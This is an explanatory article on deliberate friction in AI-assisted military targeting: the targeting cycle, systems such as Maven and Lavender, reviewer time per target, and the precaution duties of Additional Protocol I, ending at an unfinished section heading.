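# Deliberate Friction in AI-Assisted Decisions to Use Force

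## How a decision to strike is made and why it takes time

Deliberate friction is a delay, check or required approval that an armed force or government keeps or adds on purpose so that someone can examine a decision to use force and refuse it. The practice is older than computers. Commanders have long needed a lawyer's view or a superior's signature before certain attacks. It has become a current policy question because armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, rank and propose targets much faster than human staffs could, but people still need time to check those targets.

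The checks belong to a routine that militaries call the targeting cycle. It runs from setting objectives, through finding, checking and approving targets, to striking them and assessing the result. Forces divide the cycle differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual from the most senior US officers, has six phases. Blanchard and Bruun's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), condenses several countries' versions into four. In practice, staffs work on several phases at once.

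### A planned target

Suppose a force wants to stop an enemy tank brigade from moving, and the brigade gets its fuel from a depot at the edge of a town. The force follows the American procedure for deciding whether to strike the depot.

The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in the operation, has already set objectives and said which kinds of target matter most. Intelligence analysts use that guidance to study the enemy's fuel supply as a whole, look for the parts the brigade could not quickly replace, and settle on the depot. One of the force's components, such as its air or land command, nominates it as a target, and analysts open an electronic folder for imagery, coordinates, intelligence and legal notes. Filling the folder is slow because analysts must find out how much fuel the brigade holds in reserve, how long repairs would take, and who else uses the depot.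 If the answers aren't in the databases, someone has to request new surveillance and wait for it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that demand for surveillance has generally exceeded supply.

National intelligence agencies may then check the analysts' work, a step the US military calls vetting. They look for signs that the staff has misunderstood what the depot is or missed a civilian use. Under rules that date from 2018, this check is optional and the agencies' reply does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and leave less attention for the risky cases.

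Every planned target must be validated. A board or similar body confirms that the depot fits the commander's guidance and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. Staff also keep an up-to-date no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

Specialists next work out which munition, fuze and angle of approach would put the depot out of action, and they usually prepare several options. Each option needs its own estimate of civilian harm, since a large bomb may damage houses that a small one would not. Trained and certified staff make these estimates by a standard method, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out basing a decision on a casualty estimate alone. If the expected harm passes a threshold for that theatre of war, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. This referral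 is among the clearest examples of deliberate friction in US procedure.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews both the choice of target and the forces assigned to it, then advises the commander, who decides. For the depot, a good lawyer would ask what the town uses the fuel for, because if it also powers the hospital's generators, the depot has a civilian value that someone must weigh. Similarly, NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

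By now the depot is one target on a long list. A coordination board, often under the deputy commander, compares the list with the operation's priorities, and the commander approves, amends or rejects it. Because the commander is deciding on the whole list, lower-level staff must already have done most of the scrutiny of each target.

Planners then assign aircraft, munitions and refuelling, and the crew studies the folder. The situation may have changed since validation, so on the day of the strike operators confirm that the depot is at the location given in the folder, that it is still what the analysts thought it was, and that destroying it still serves the plan. If it is no longer a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. At this stage the force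 can also compare its estimates of harm with what happened.

In an illustrative timetable for air operations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow about 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. Staffs work on at least five daily plans at once: one being assessed, one being carried out and three being prepared. Seventy-two hours is roughly the time it takes to schedule an attack on something the staff already understands. The timetable leaves out most of the depot's history, because regional commands maintain target databases in peacetime, sometimes long before anyone expects to use them.

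### A target that appears during operations

Now suppose the depot is empty, and a drone crew spots a column of fuel lorries heading for the brigade. Nobody has planned an attack on the column, and it may be under cover in an hour.

Deliberate targeting deals with targets planned in advance, while dynamic targeting deals with those that appear during operations and need a quick decision, usually within the current 24-hour period. The US military called these "planned" and "immediate" targeting until the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised the 2002 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*. The old names were arguably clearer, because the difference lies only in the time available, and the same lorry can fall under either heading.

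US forces break the dynamic version into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The crew detects the column, determines its identity and exact position, and keeps it in view. If they lose it, they may have to start again. The "target" step includes nearly all the work that took days for the depot. Staff validate the column as a target, look up restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm, make sure no friendly aircraft are in the way, and get approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can be time-consuming, and let staffs begin parts of it before the earlier steps are finished.

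They also hold both kinds of targeting to the same general standard of diligence, but accept that the file on a dynamic target may contain less information. The file is complete enough when it meets the operational and legal requirements for the attack. This position is coherent, but it depends heavily on the person who must judge within minutes whether a particular file is sufficient, and on that person's freedom to wait if it isn't.

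Much of the speed comes from decisions made beforehand. A commander can say in advance which targets justify haste, delegate the authority to strike them, and have staffs rehearse. For some targets, such as a missile launcher they expect to find, planners prepare the attack and then wait until the target appears. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete almost the whole sequence with a much shorter approval process.

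The pace of a strike depends partly on the enemy, but a commander can also speed it up by accepting more risk to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that in a major war a commander may accept a higher risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, whereas in a limited operation the same concern for civilians may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

The procedures in NATO's manual do not apply to close combat and do not restrict self-defence, so a platoon under fire can shoot back without convening a board. Only an outline of dynamic targeting is public, because the detailed manual shared by all the main US services, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is restricted.

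### Friction by accident and on purpose

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* was published in 1832, brought the word "friction" into military thought. He used it for the things that make even simple tasks hard in war, such as tired men, bad weather and lost messages. Nobody adds this kind of friction on purpose, and every competent staff tries to reduce it.

Review, a second opinion and approval from superiors also slow an attack, but they exist to catch mistakes. This protective delay is easy to confuse with delay that has no such purpose. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, lists time delays, the limits of human attention, "bureaucratic friction" and political oversight together as things that stand between having destructive power and using it, and adds legal review as a further constraint. The list fairly describes how armed forces have worked,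 but only some of its items exist to protect anyone.

The same delay can be both ordinary friction and a safeguard. Suppose fog grounds the aircraft that were going to hit the depot, and overnight an analyst who is still going through the imagery notices families sheltering in its offices. The fog was an accident, but the delay it caused served the same purpose as a review. Or suppose the legal review of the depot takes twenty minutes, but the file sits for six hours because the lawyer is asleep. The review protects people, but the six-hour wait is ordinary friction unless somebody uses it to look at the target again.

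When building a target folder took days of work, that work limited how many targets a staff could put forward and gave the people doing it time to have doubts. No regulation listed this as a safeguard, so a force that automates the work can lose a protection without anyone deciding to give it up.

Delay can also harm civilians, because the information about a validated target can go out of date. A brigade may move out and a family may move in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before an attack, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. To count as deliberate friction, rather than just the friction Clausewitz described, a delay must allow someone to examine the decision and someone to say no at the end.

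### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Neither autonomous weapons nor decision-support systems depend on recent AI. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, decision-support systems go back to the 1970s, and the early ones ran on elaborate handwritten decision trees. An older system might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and would give the same answer every time. Newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data, and their users often cannot trace how they produced an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI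 in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" suggests the software strengthens human judgement, when they find many cases where it seems to weaken it.

Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the mission execution stage of the cycle, while decision-support systems can be used at almost any stage, from sorting intelligence to suggesting which weapon to use. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier can attack at once, whereas the same error by decision-support software leads to no attack until a person acts on it.

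With decision-support software, unlike an autonomous weapon, a person decides whether to strike. How much this difference matters depends on what that person has time to do. An officer who approves recommendations faster than anyone could check them is still formally the one who decides. Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk that such a person becomes a passive approver, and they note that the line between the two technologies can blur depending on how a force uses them. The concern about speed applies to both, although Wood and colleagues are right to warn that an objection to one type of military AI may not apply to another. In both cases, the question is whether a human had a real opportunity to find the mistake before the weapon struck. With decision-support software, that opportunity comes between the recommendation and the approval. With an autonomous weapon, it comes mostly before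 activation, when someone decides where, for how long and against what to use it, although some designs also let an operator watch and override the weapon.

In 2018 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff anticipated part of this problem. They encouraged commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where possible, but in the same appendix told them to "avoid the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Their example was weather data that passes from machine to machine, so that the user never learns that it has expired.

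### The legal rules in brief

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, shape most of the checks above.

The principle of *distinction* allows attackers to aim only at enemy fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building or other object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time.

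Under the rule on precautions in attack, attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and, where possible, warn civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test applies to what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so the final death toll does not determine whether the attack was proportionate.

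A separate body of law governs whether a state may go to war. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another. The two recognised exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the Security Council. The two bodies of law operate independently. A state fighting in lawful self-defence can still carry out unlawful attacks, and an aggressor's pilots are still bound by distinction, precautions and proportionality on every mission. Different people are also responsible for each body of law. The ministers who decide to go to war will probably never see the fuel depot's folder, and the lawyer who reviews it has no say in their decision.

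## Which steps AI shortens, and what that leaves for human review

Armed forces have automated the early steps of the targeting cycle far more than the final ones. Software now does much of the searching, sorting and matching that analysts used to spend their days on, while a person still has to judge whether a target is lawful and whether to strike it. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting.

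The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from Palantir, from officials who want more of it, and from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, combined these accounts with unpublished Palantir documents.

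### From sensor data to a strike plan

To track the column of fuel lorries before Maven, a staff might have had drone video in one system, radar in another and intercepted signals on a printout from a terminal elsewhere. Maven puts all of it on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. He was the project's chief advocate and the figure sounds like an impression, but most of the time saved does come from gathering data faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them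 in minutes, with possible targets already marked.

Computer-vision models find lorries in video and draw a yellow box around them. Software can process far more imagery than people can. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Analysts remain responsible for confirming or correcting the labels. The change is also less complete than the demonstrations suggest. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) complains that US analysts still scan much of their imagery by hand. She used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery for the US government.

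The next step is ranking targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and order them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Maven also matches weapons to targets. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the lorries, based on time, distance and fuel. The system then drafts a course of action that covers the direction of attack and the munitions, and can suggest the order in which to hit several targets, as Manson told Texas Public Radio in *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also includes estimating civilian harm among the tasks that AI tools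 perform or assist.

A person still approves the targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's first director, explained how this usually works at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. A three-star officer who commands the air or another component decides whether to hit the nominated targets, relying on staff to explain why each is on the list. Shanahan said the whole process can take "single-digit minutes" for a dynamic target.

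In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points where people intervene in the Maven teams' own model of the decision process, as she told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor.

It is less clear that any rule keeps a person at the end of the cycle. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) states that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Manson and Shanahan both describe a looser requirement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Shanahan pointed out that it does not prohibit AI-enabled lethal autonomous weapons, though it requires senior review before anyone designs or fields one. Habit and commanders' choices seem to keep a person in that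 position at least as much as policy does.

### What the language model adds

In late 2024 Palantir began connecting Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to its software on classified networks. Accounts of Claude's part in the 2026 Iran campaign differ. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps other modules work together but does not itself recommend targets. Manson takes a similar view in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), saying that language models don't find the targets but do speed up the steps around them. Central Command told her that its AI tools generate "points of interest", a military phrase for everything short of a decision to target.

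These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Vision models can find the lorries while a language model sorts thousands of such detections into a list that an officer can question in plain English. Whether that list counts as a recommendation is partly a matter of wording, since an officer with little time will start at the top. Air Force Times also reports, without giving a source, that Claude drafts a legal justification for each strike. If true, this would matter a great deal, because legal review is one of the main checks on all the earlier steps.

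The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to other AI companies.

### How often the software is right

The most specific public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. Pentagon data published that year by Bloomberg, and repeated by Air Force Times, showed that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The reported figures don't separate missed targets from false identifications, such as a tractor labelled a missile launcher. Human reviewers have to catch the false identifications, but missed targets get away without reaching them.

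No newer figure appears to be public. The NGA, which produces Maven's vision models, advertises "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and the trade publication MeriTalk reports that the agency has accredited one Maven model under formal criteria. CSIS writes that the system has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, so the old numbers probably understate what the software can do now. Outsiders can't tell by how much, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance in Iran.

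A high recognition score would still cover only part of what an attack requires. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while for targeting it can matter legally whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian tanks that look much alike. A model can also correctly identify the lorries without any information on whether their fuel is going to a brigade or a hospital.

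Reviewers also cannot safely rely on the software's confidence scores. In 2021, a general told Defense One that an experimental US Air Force targeting program was about 25 percent accurate in real conditions, while its confidence scores were 90 percent. Pierson finds little official guidance on how staff should handle such scores.

### How fast, and according to whom

The largest claimed gain in speed comes from an exercise. In late 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on its home base in North Carolina, then sent the data to a Marine missile system, which hit the tank. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in 2024 that this handover took 743 minutes the first time and now took less than one, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.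 His figure measures how quickly a target passes from the people who found it to the people who fire. In the exercise, nobody had to check whether civilians lived near the target.

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of the same exercises, Probasco (2024) found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped that firing units could eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

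An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models then made it another five times faster. Manson says in GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe capacity, and nobody has published the tests behind them. Central Command's leaders have said that AI sometimes reduces days or hours of work to seconds, but they did not specify which work.

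In the Iran campaign, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours after the attack began on 28 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted by The News. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of 342 a day. By the third week, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor.

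It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Experts cited by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ put it at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when Maven did not exist. The two figures can't both describe strikes per day, so the tenfold figure may describe how fast a staff can prepare targets. Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who studies military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Manson said the numbers need not be the result of AI at all. Her caution seems right, because the daily count also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets the staff had ready before the war. Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* show that classified use of Maven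 rose 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign. That is good evidence that staffs relied on it, but the Pentagon would not give examples of what they used it for.

Britain makes a similar claim for ASGARD, a digital targeting system that its army tried out in Estonia during a NATO exercise in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Ministry of Defence presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and to double the army's lethality. The army took the prototype to Estonia about four months after signing the contract, and the system reportedly keeps a human in the loop. The range "hours or days" is too wide to show which steps got faster, or whether anyone timed the checks.

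### The Israeli systems reported in Gaza

Reports on two Israeli systems used in Gaza are unusual because they include how long people spent reviewing targets. The Gospel marks buildings and other structures, and can generate dozens of targets in a day, according to reporting that Common Dreams summarises. The main account of Lavender, which marks people, is +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation *'Lavender'*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand involvement.

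Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many listed characteristics each person matched. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army did not require them to examine thoroughly why the machine had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target. The check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man (Fortune, 2024), although the officers knew the system was only about 90 percent accurate.

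At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. If 90 percent accuracy means that one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Confirming that a target is male would not catch any of the men listed by mistake.

The Israeli military disputes the account. In a statement quoted in The Conversation, it said that it directs its strikes only at military targets and operatives, and that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the law blog Opinio Juris, reports that the military also rejected "outright" the charge that its AI tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

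The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. They and the military disagree about whether the army required a real check in those first weeks. Their accounts may not conflict on the length of the checks, since an officer can spend 20 seconds on a target and still comply with a rule that every target be examined independently. Records of how long reviewers had each file open would resolve much of the dispute, and Manson has called for the US military to disclose how long it spends on each decision.

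### The arithmetic of review capacity

Review capacity is the human time available for checking targets, divided by the number of targets. The calculation here uses the number of targets from the first day in Iran. The staffing figures are illustrative, because the US military has not published how many people checked its targets or how long they took.

One person reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours, one at a time and without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each. This figure is not an observed review time, because staffs divide the work among many people.

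If 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift during the day, they have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of a thousand targets. In that time, a reviewer could probably read a well-prepared file and compare it with a recent image, but could not ask for new surveillance and wait for the result. If a full check takes two person-hours, a thousand targets need 2,000 person-hours, or about 167 reviewers on 12-hour shifts.

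The same sums for other rates, with every target needing a full check:

| Targets per day | Average interval | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for a two-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (typical later in the Iran campaign) | 216 seconds | 36 minutes | 67 |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes | 167 |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity with language models) | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 834 |

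Review during the campaign takes considerably less time if staff vetted many of the targets beforehand. Shanahan assumes that many of the first day's targets got quick approval because they came from a standing list. Suppose 900 of the thousand had already passed a full check and needed only ten minutes each to confirm that nothing had changed, while 100 were new. The old targets would take 150 hours and the new ones 200, so 30 reviewers would be enough. On these assumptions, a thousand strikes in a day is compatible with careful review.

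But the prepared list of targets runs out, and Shanahan says commanders start demanding more after about two weeks of any campaign. A later day with 400 new targets would need 67 reviewers, more than twice as many as the first day's 1,000 targets, so the checks may not be thinnest on the busiest day.

The calculation also depends on those ten minutes being enough. Vetting targets in advance moves the work to a calmer period, but the information may be out of date by the time of a strike. Some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. A reviewer who relies on an old check can miss a change as large as a naval building becoming a school, as happened at Minab.

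### The bottleneck moves to verification

Suppose a staff needs eight hours to build a target file and two to check it, so checking takes a fifth of the total time. If software cuts the eight hours to five minutes, checking still takes two hours but now makes up 96 percent of the total. A commander who wants the next target sooner can then save much time only by shortening the review.

With AI, the same staff can nominate many more targets, so files awaiting review pile up. The force can add reviewers, let the files wait, or shorten each review.

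Adding reviewers is difficult. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. The Pentagon cut the staff of its centre for protecting civilians by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one in early 2026, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. Letting files wait is unpopular in a campaign that publishes its daily count of targets struck. The easiest way to keep up is to spend less time on each check, which nobody has to order. Shanahan worries that pressure for more targets will end in rubber-stamping.

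Some officers have treated human review as an obstacle. According to +972 Magazine, a commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, wrote before Lavender became public that people were a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets. Another Israeli officer told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". That was almost certainly true with the staff that officer had, but it may not have been true with a larger staff or a shorter list of targets.

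Software can also speed up verification, which is the best reason to doubt that time pressure must lead to worse checks. Shanahan would like AI to flag targets when another source, such as Google Maps, contradicts the target file. Manson describes an early case in which an algorithm quickly spotted a farmer walking across a field that US forces were about to strike. The people watching took around 40 seconds to see him and called off the attack in time. With such a tool, a reviewer can do more to protect civilians in the same amount of time. The fair comparison is therefore between hurried reviewers who have this help and unhurried reviewers who don't, but there are no public data with which to make it.

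Automated cross-checks can only compare information that somebody has already collected and connected, and faster computers won't change that. At least two US intelligence databases have never had a link to the official target database. Other questions need fresh observation. To learn whether families return to a building at night, someone has to keep a camera on it until night. Staffs call this establishing the pattern of life, meaning who is present at a place and what they do there, and it takes as long as the daily routines being observed.

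## The duty to take precautions when the attacker chose the pace

The law of war requires an armed force to take feasible precautions before an attack, though not to watch every building overnight. What is feasible depends partly on how much time the force has. But an attacker with AI often decides how much time it has, by choosing how many targets to strike in a day and how many people will check them.

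The duties that take time are in Article 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Several apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a group that can include the staff who draw up a target list as well as the commander who approves it.

### What Article 57 requires people to do

In all military operations, forces must take constant care to spare civilians. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that this duty has legal force of its own, because "military operations" covers troop movements and other preparations for combat as well as attacks. The duty is vague and requires no particular delay, but on Quéguiner's reading it probably applies when a headquarters decides how many targets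 it wants each day.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. This includes collecting information, judging how reliable it is and getting it to the person who decides. Quéguiner treats this as a duty of effort. A commander need not own advanced sensors, but must use the best means reasonably available and get more information in case of doubt. The staff also have to study the target's surroundings to estimate the harm to civilians. If time has passed since they checked, they have to check again.

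This work suffers when it is rushed. Human Rights Watch, cited by Quéguiner, found that US estimates of civilian harm during the 2003 invasion of Iraq usually worked well for planned targets. It also found that when targets appeared suddenly, staff had no time to make precise estimates, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

The next duty is to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that missed would probably fall in the river. In the Second World War, Allied bombers hit factories in German-occupied countries when the workers were away. To do this, a force has to learn the workers' schedule and wait. Planners who can get a similar military advantage from several targets must pick the one that endangers civilians least, so they need to have studied more than one.

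Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Civilians need time to act on a warning, but in Lebanon in 2006, Israeli forces reportedly dropped some leaflets only two hours before a threatened attack. A warning can also come too early. On 12 April 1999, NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities that it might bomb the state broadcaster in Belgrade. By the time it did so on 23 April, the threat no longer seemed plausible. Civilians who stay after a warning keep their legal protection.

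Finally, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they had been bombing in Kosovo was military, because Yugoslav forces didn't usually travel in such large groups. They paused the bombing for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to check. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the attack. The pause was proper, but NATO had already bombed the convoy by then. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later concluded that flying lower would have made it easier to avoid bombing the refugees in the convoy.

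This last duty binds aircrews as well as planners. If a crew finds a red cross on what they thought was a command post, they must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. They may not bomb without it. Article 57 thus contains a form of deliberate friction, because the attack stops unless someone can give a reason to continue.

### States outside the treaty

Additional Protocol I had 173 parties when Sassòli and Quintin (2014) reviewed these rules in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey were not parties then and still aren't, so the treaty bound neither the United States nor Iran in the 2026 campaign.

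Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC's study of customary law, which Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) summarise in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, includes both constant care and the duty to take all feasible precautions. Sassòli and Quintin find that the US government accepts constant care as customary and has put the rule in its military manuals.

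The United States objects to the word "feasible", prefers "practicable", and judges commanders by whether they acted reasonably. Sassòli and Quintin think "feasible" is the more demanding standard and has wider support among states. Under either wording, an attacker can argue that there was no time for a check.

### When the attacker is unsure

Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A house, school, place of worship or other object that normally serves civilians also counts as civilian when there is doubt about whether the enemy is using it for military action.

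Lawyers disagree about how much doubt is enough. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty calls for more information, and if necessary more reconnaissance, even when there is only "slight doubt". Several specialists in targeting law consider that too strict. Sassòli and Quintin also concluded in 2014 that the presumption about objects was not yet customary law, largely because of US resistance. Critics feared that the presumption would tempt defenders to hide troops in civilian buildings. But in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual*, which now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military targets.

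Even without a presumption, uncertainty is not permission to attack. Sassòli and Quintin argue that an attacker who has doubts and could resolve them, but doesn't try, is deliberately launching an indiscriminate attack.

The rules on doubt work less well when reviewers are in a hurry. A reviewer who has looked at a file for 20 seconds may have no doubts, because the details that raise doubts tend to take longer to find. The rules therefore protect civilians only if somebody has first made a reasonable effort to verify the target.

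Software that scores people, such as Lavender, adds another difficulty because its users have to choose a cut-off score, and neither rule gives a percentage at which doubt ends.

### Wolf's stages of verification

Most legal writing about these systems focuses on the person who approves the target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that attackers must also take precautions at earlier points, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians.

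In legal qualification, someone decides which groups of people or kinds of object are lawful targets. In classification, software and people sort individuals or objects into targets and non-targets. In identification or location, the force establishes that a particular person or building is the one on its list. Wolf divides classification further, because the force must choose a method and the features to look for before sorting.

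| Stage | Error to prevent | Precaution | When a force can do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Treating a civilian group as a lawful target | Apply the ordinary legal test with enough evidence, as without AI | Before the campaign |
| Classification: method | Choosing a method that wrongly marks more civilians | Compare the error rates of people, software and the two together | Before the campaign |
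| Classification: features and cut-off | Relying on signs that civilians also show | Measure the error rate, improve the features, raise the cut-off | Before the campaign, then after each error |
| Classification: each target | Approving a false match | Have a trained person check the data and apply evidence the software lacked | When the target comes up |
| Identification or location | Hitting the wrong person or building | Require a closer match and confirm it by other means | Partly before, partly just before the strike |

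The last column follows from Wolf's scheme, although he does not discuss timing in this way. It matters for the argument about haste because time pressure during an attack cannot excuse an attacker's failure to test its software the year before.

Wolf saw no sign that armed forces were using AI for legal qualification. That may be changing, if Air Force Times is right that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes.

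Choosing the features is difficult when fighters don't wear uniforms, which are usually a good sign that someone is a soldier. The software then has to combine weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address, which many civilians also show. Wolf illustrates the problem with invented figures. If the software marks only people who show every sign, one in 100 of those it marks is a civilian, but it misses half of the fighters. If it marks anyone who shows 90 percent of the signs, it finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. The commander has to decide how many missed fighters to accept in order to protect civilians.

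Wolf considers measuring the error rate the first possible precaution, because without it nobody can tell how much the others would help. Suppose a slower method would halve the number of people listed by mistake. For every 1,000 names, it would remove 100 civilians if the original error rate were 20%, but only five if it were 1%. Even if the delay were the same, it would be much easier to justify at the higher error rate.

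When the software proposes a target, a reviewer can either ask whether the result looks right or check it against evidence the software did not use. Checking that the person is male, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, is a weak example of the second approach. Both approaches take time. A reviewer testing the software's conclusion needs to see at least some of the data behind it.

Identification can fail even when every earlier step was correct. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building. Tracing a phone locates its owner only if the owner still has it. In 2003 US forces tried to kill Iraqi leaders by tracing satellite phones, and Quéguiner points out that a leader could have changed phones before the attack.

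A soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform usually has to establish only that the person is a fighter. A force that uses AI to compile a list of names and looks for the people later also has to establish that it has found the right person. Using AI this way therefore adds a check, even as it speeds up the others.

### Whether self-imposed haste is an excuse

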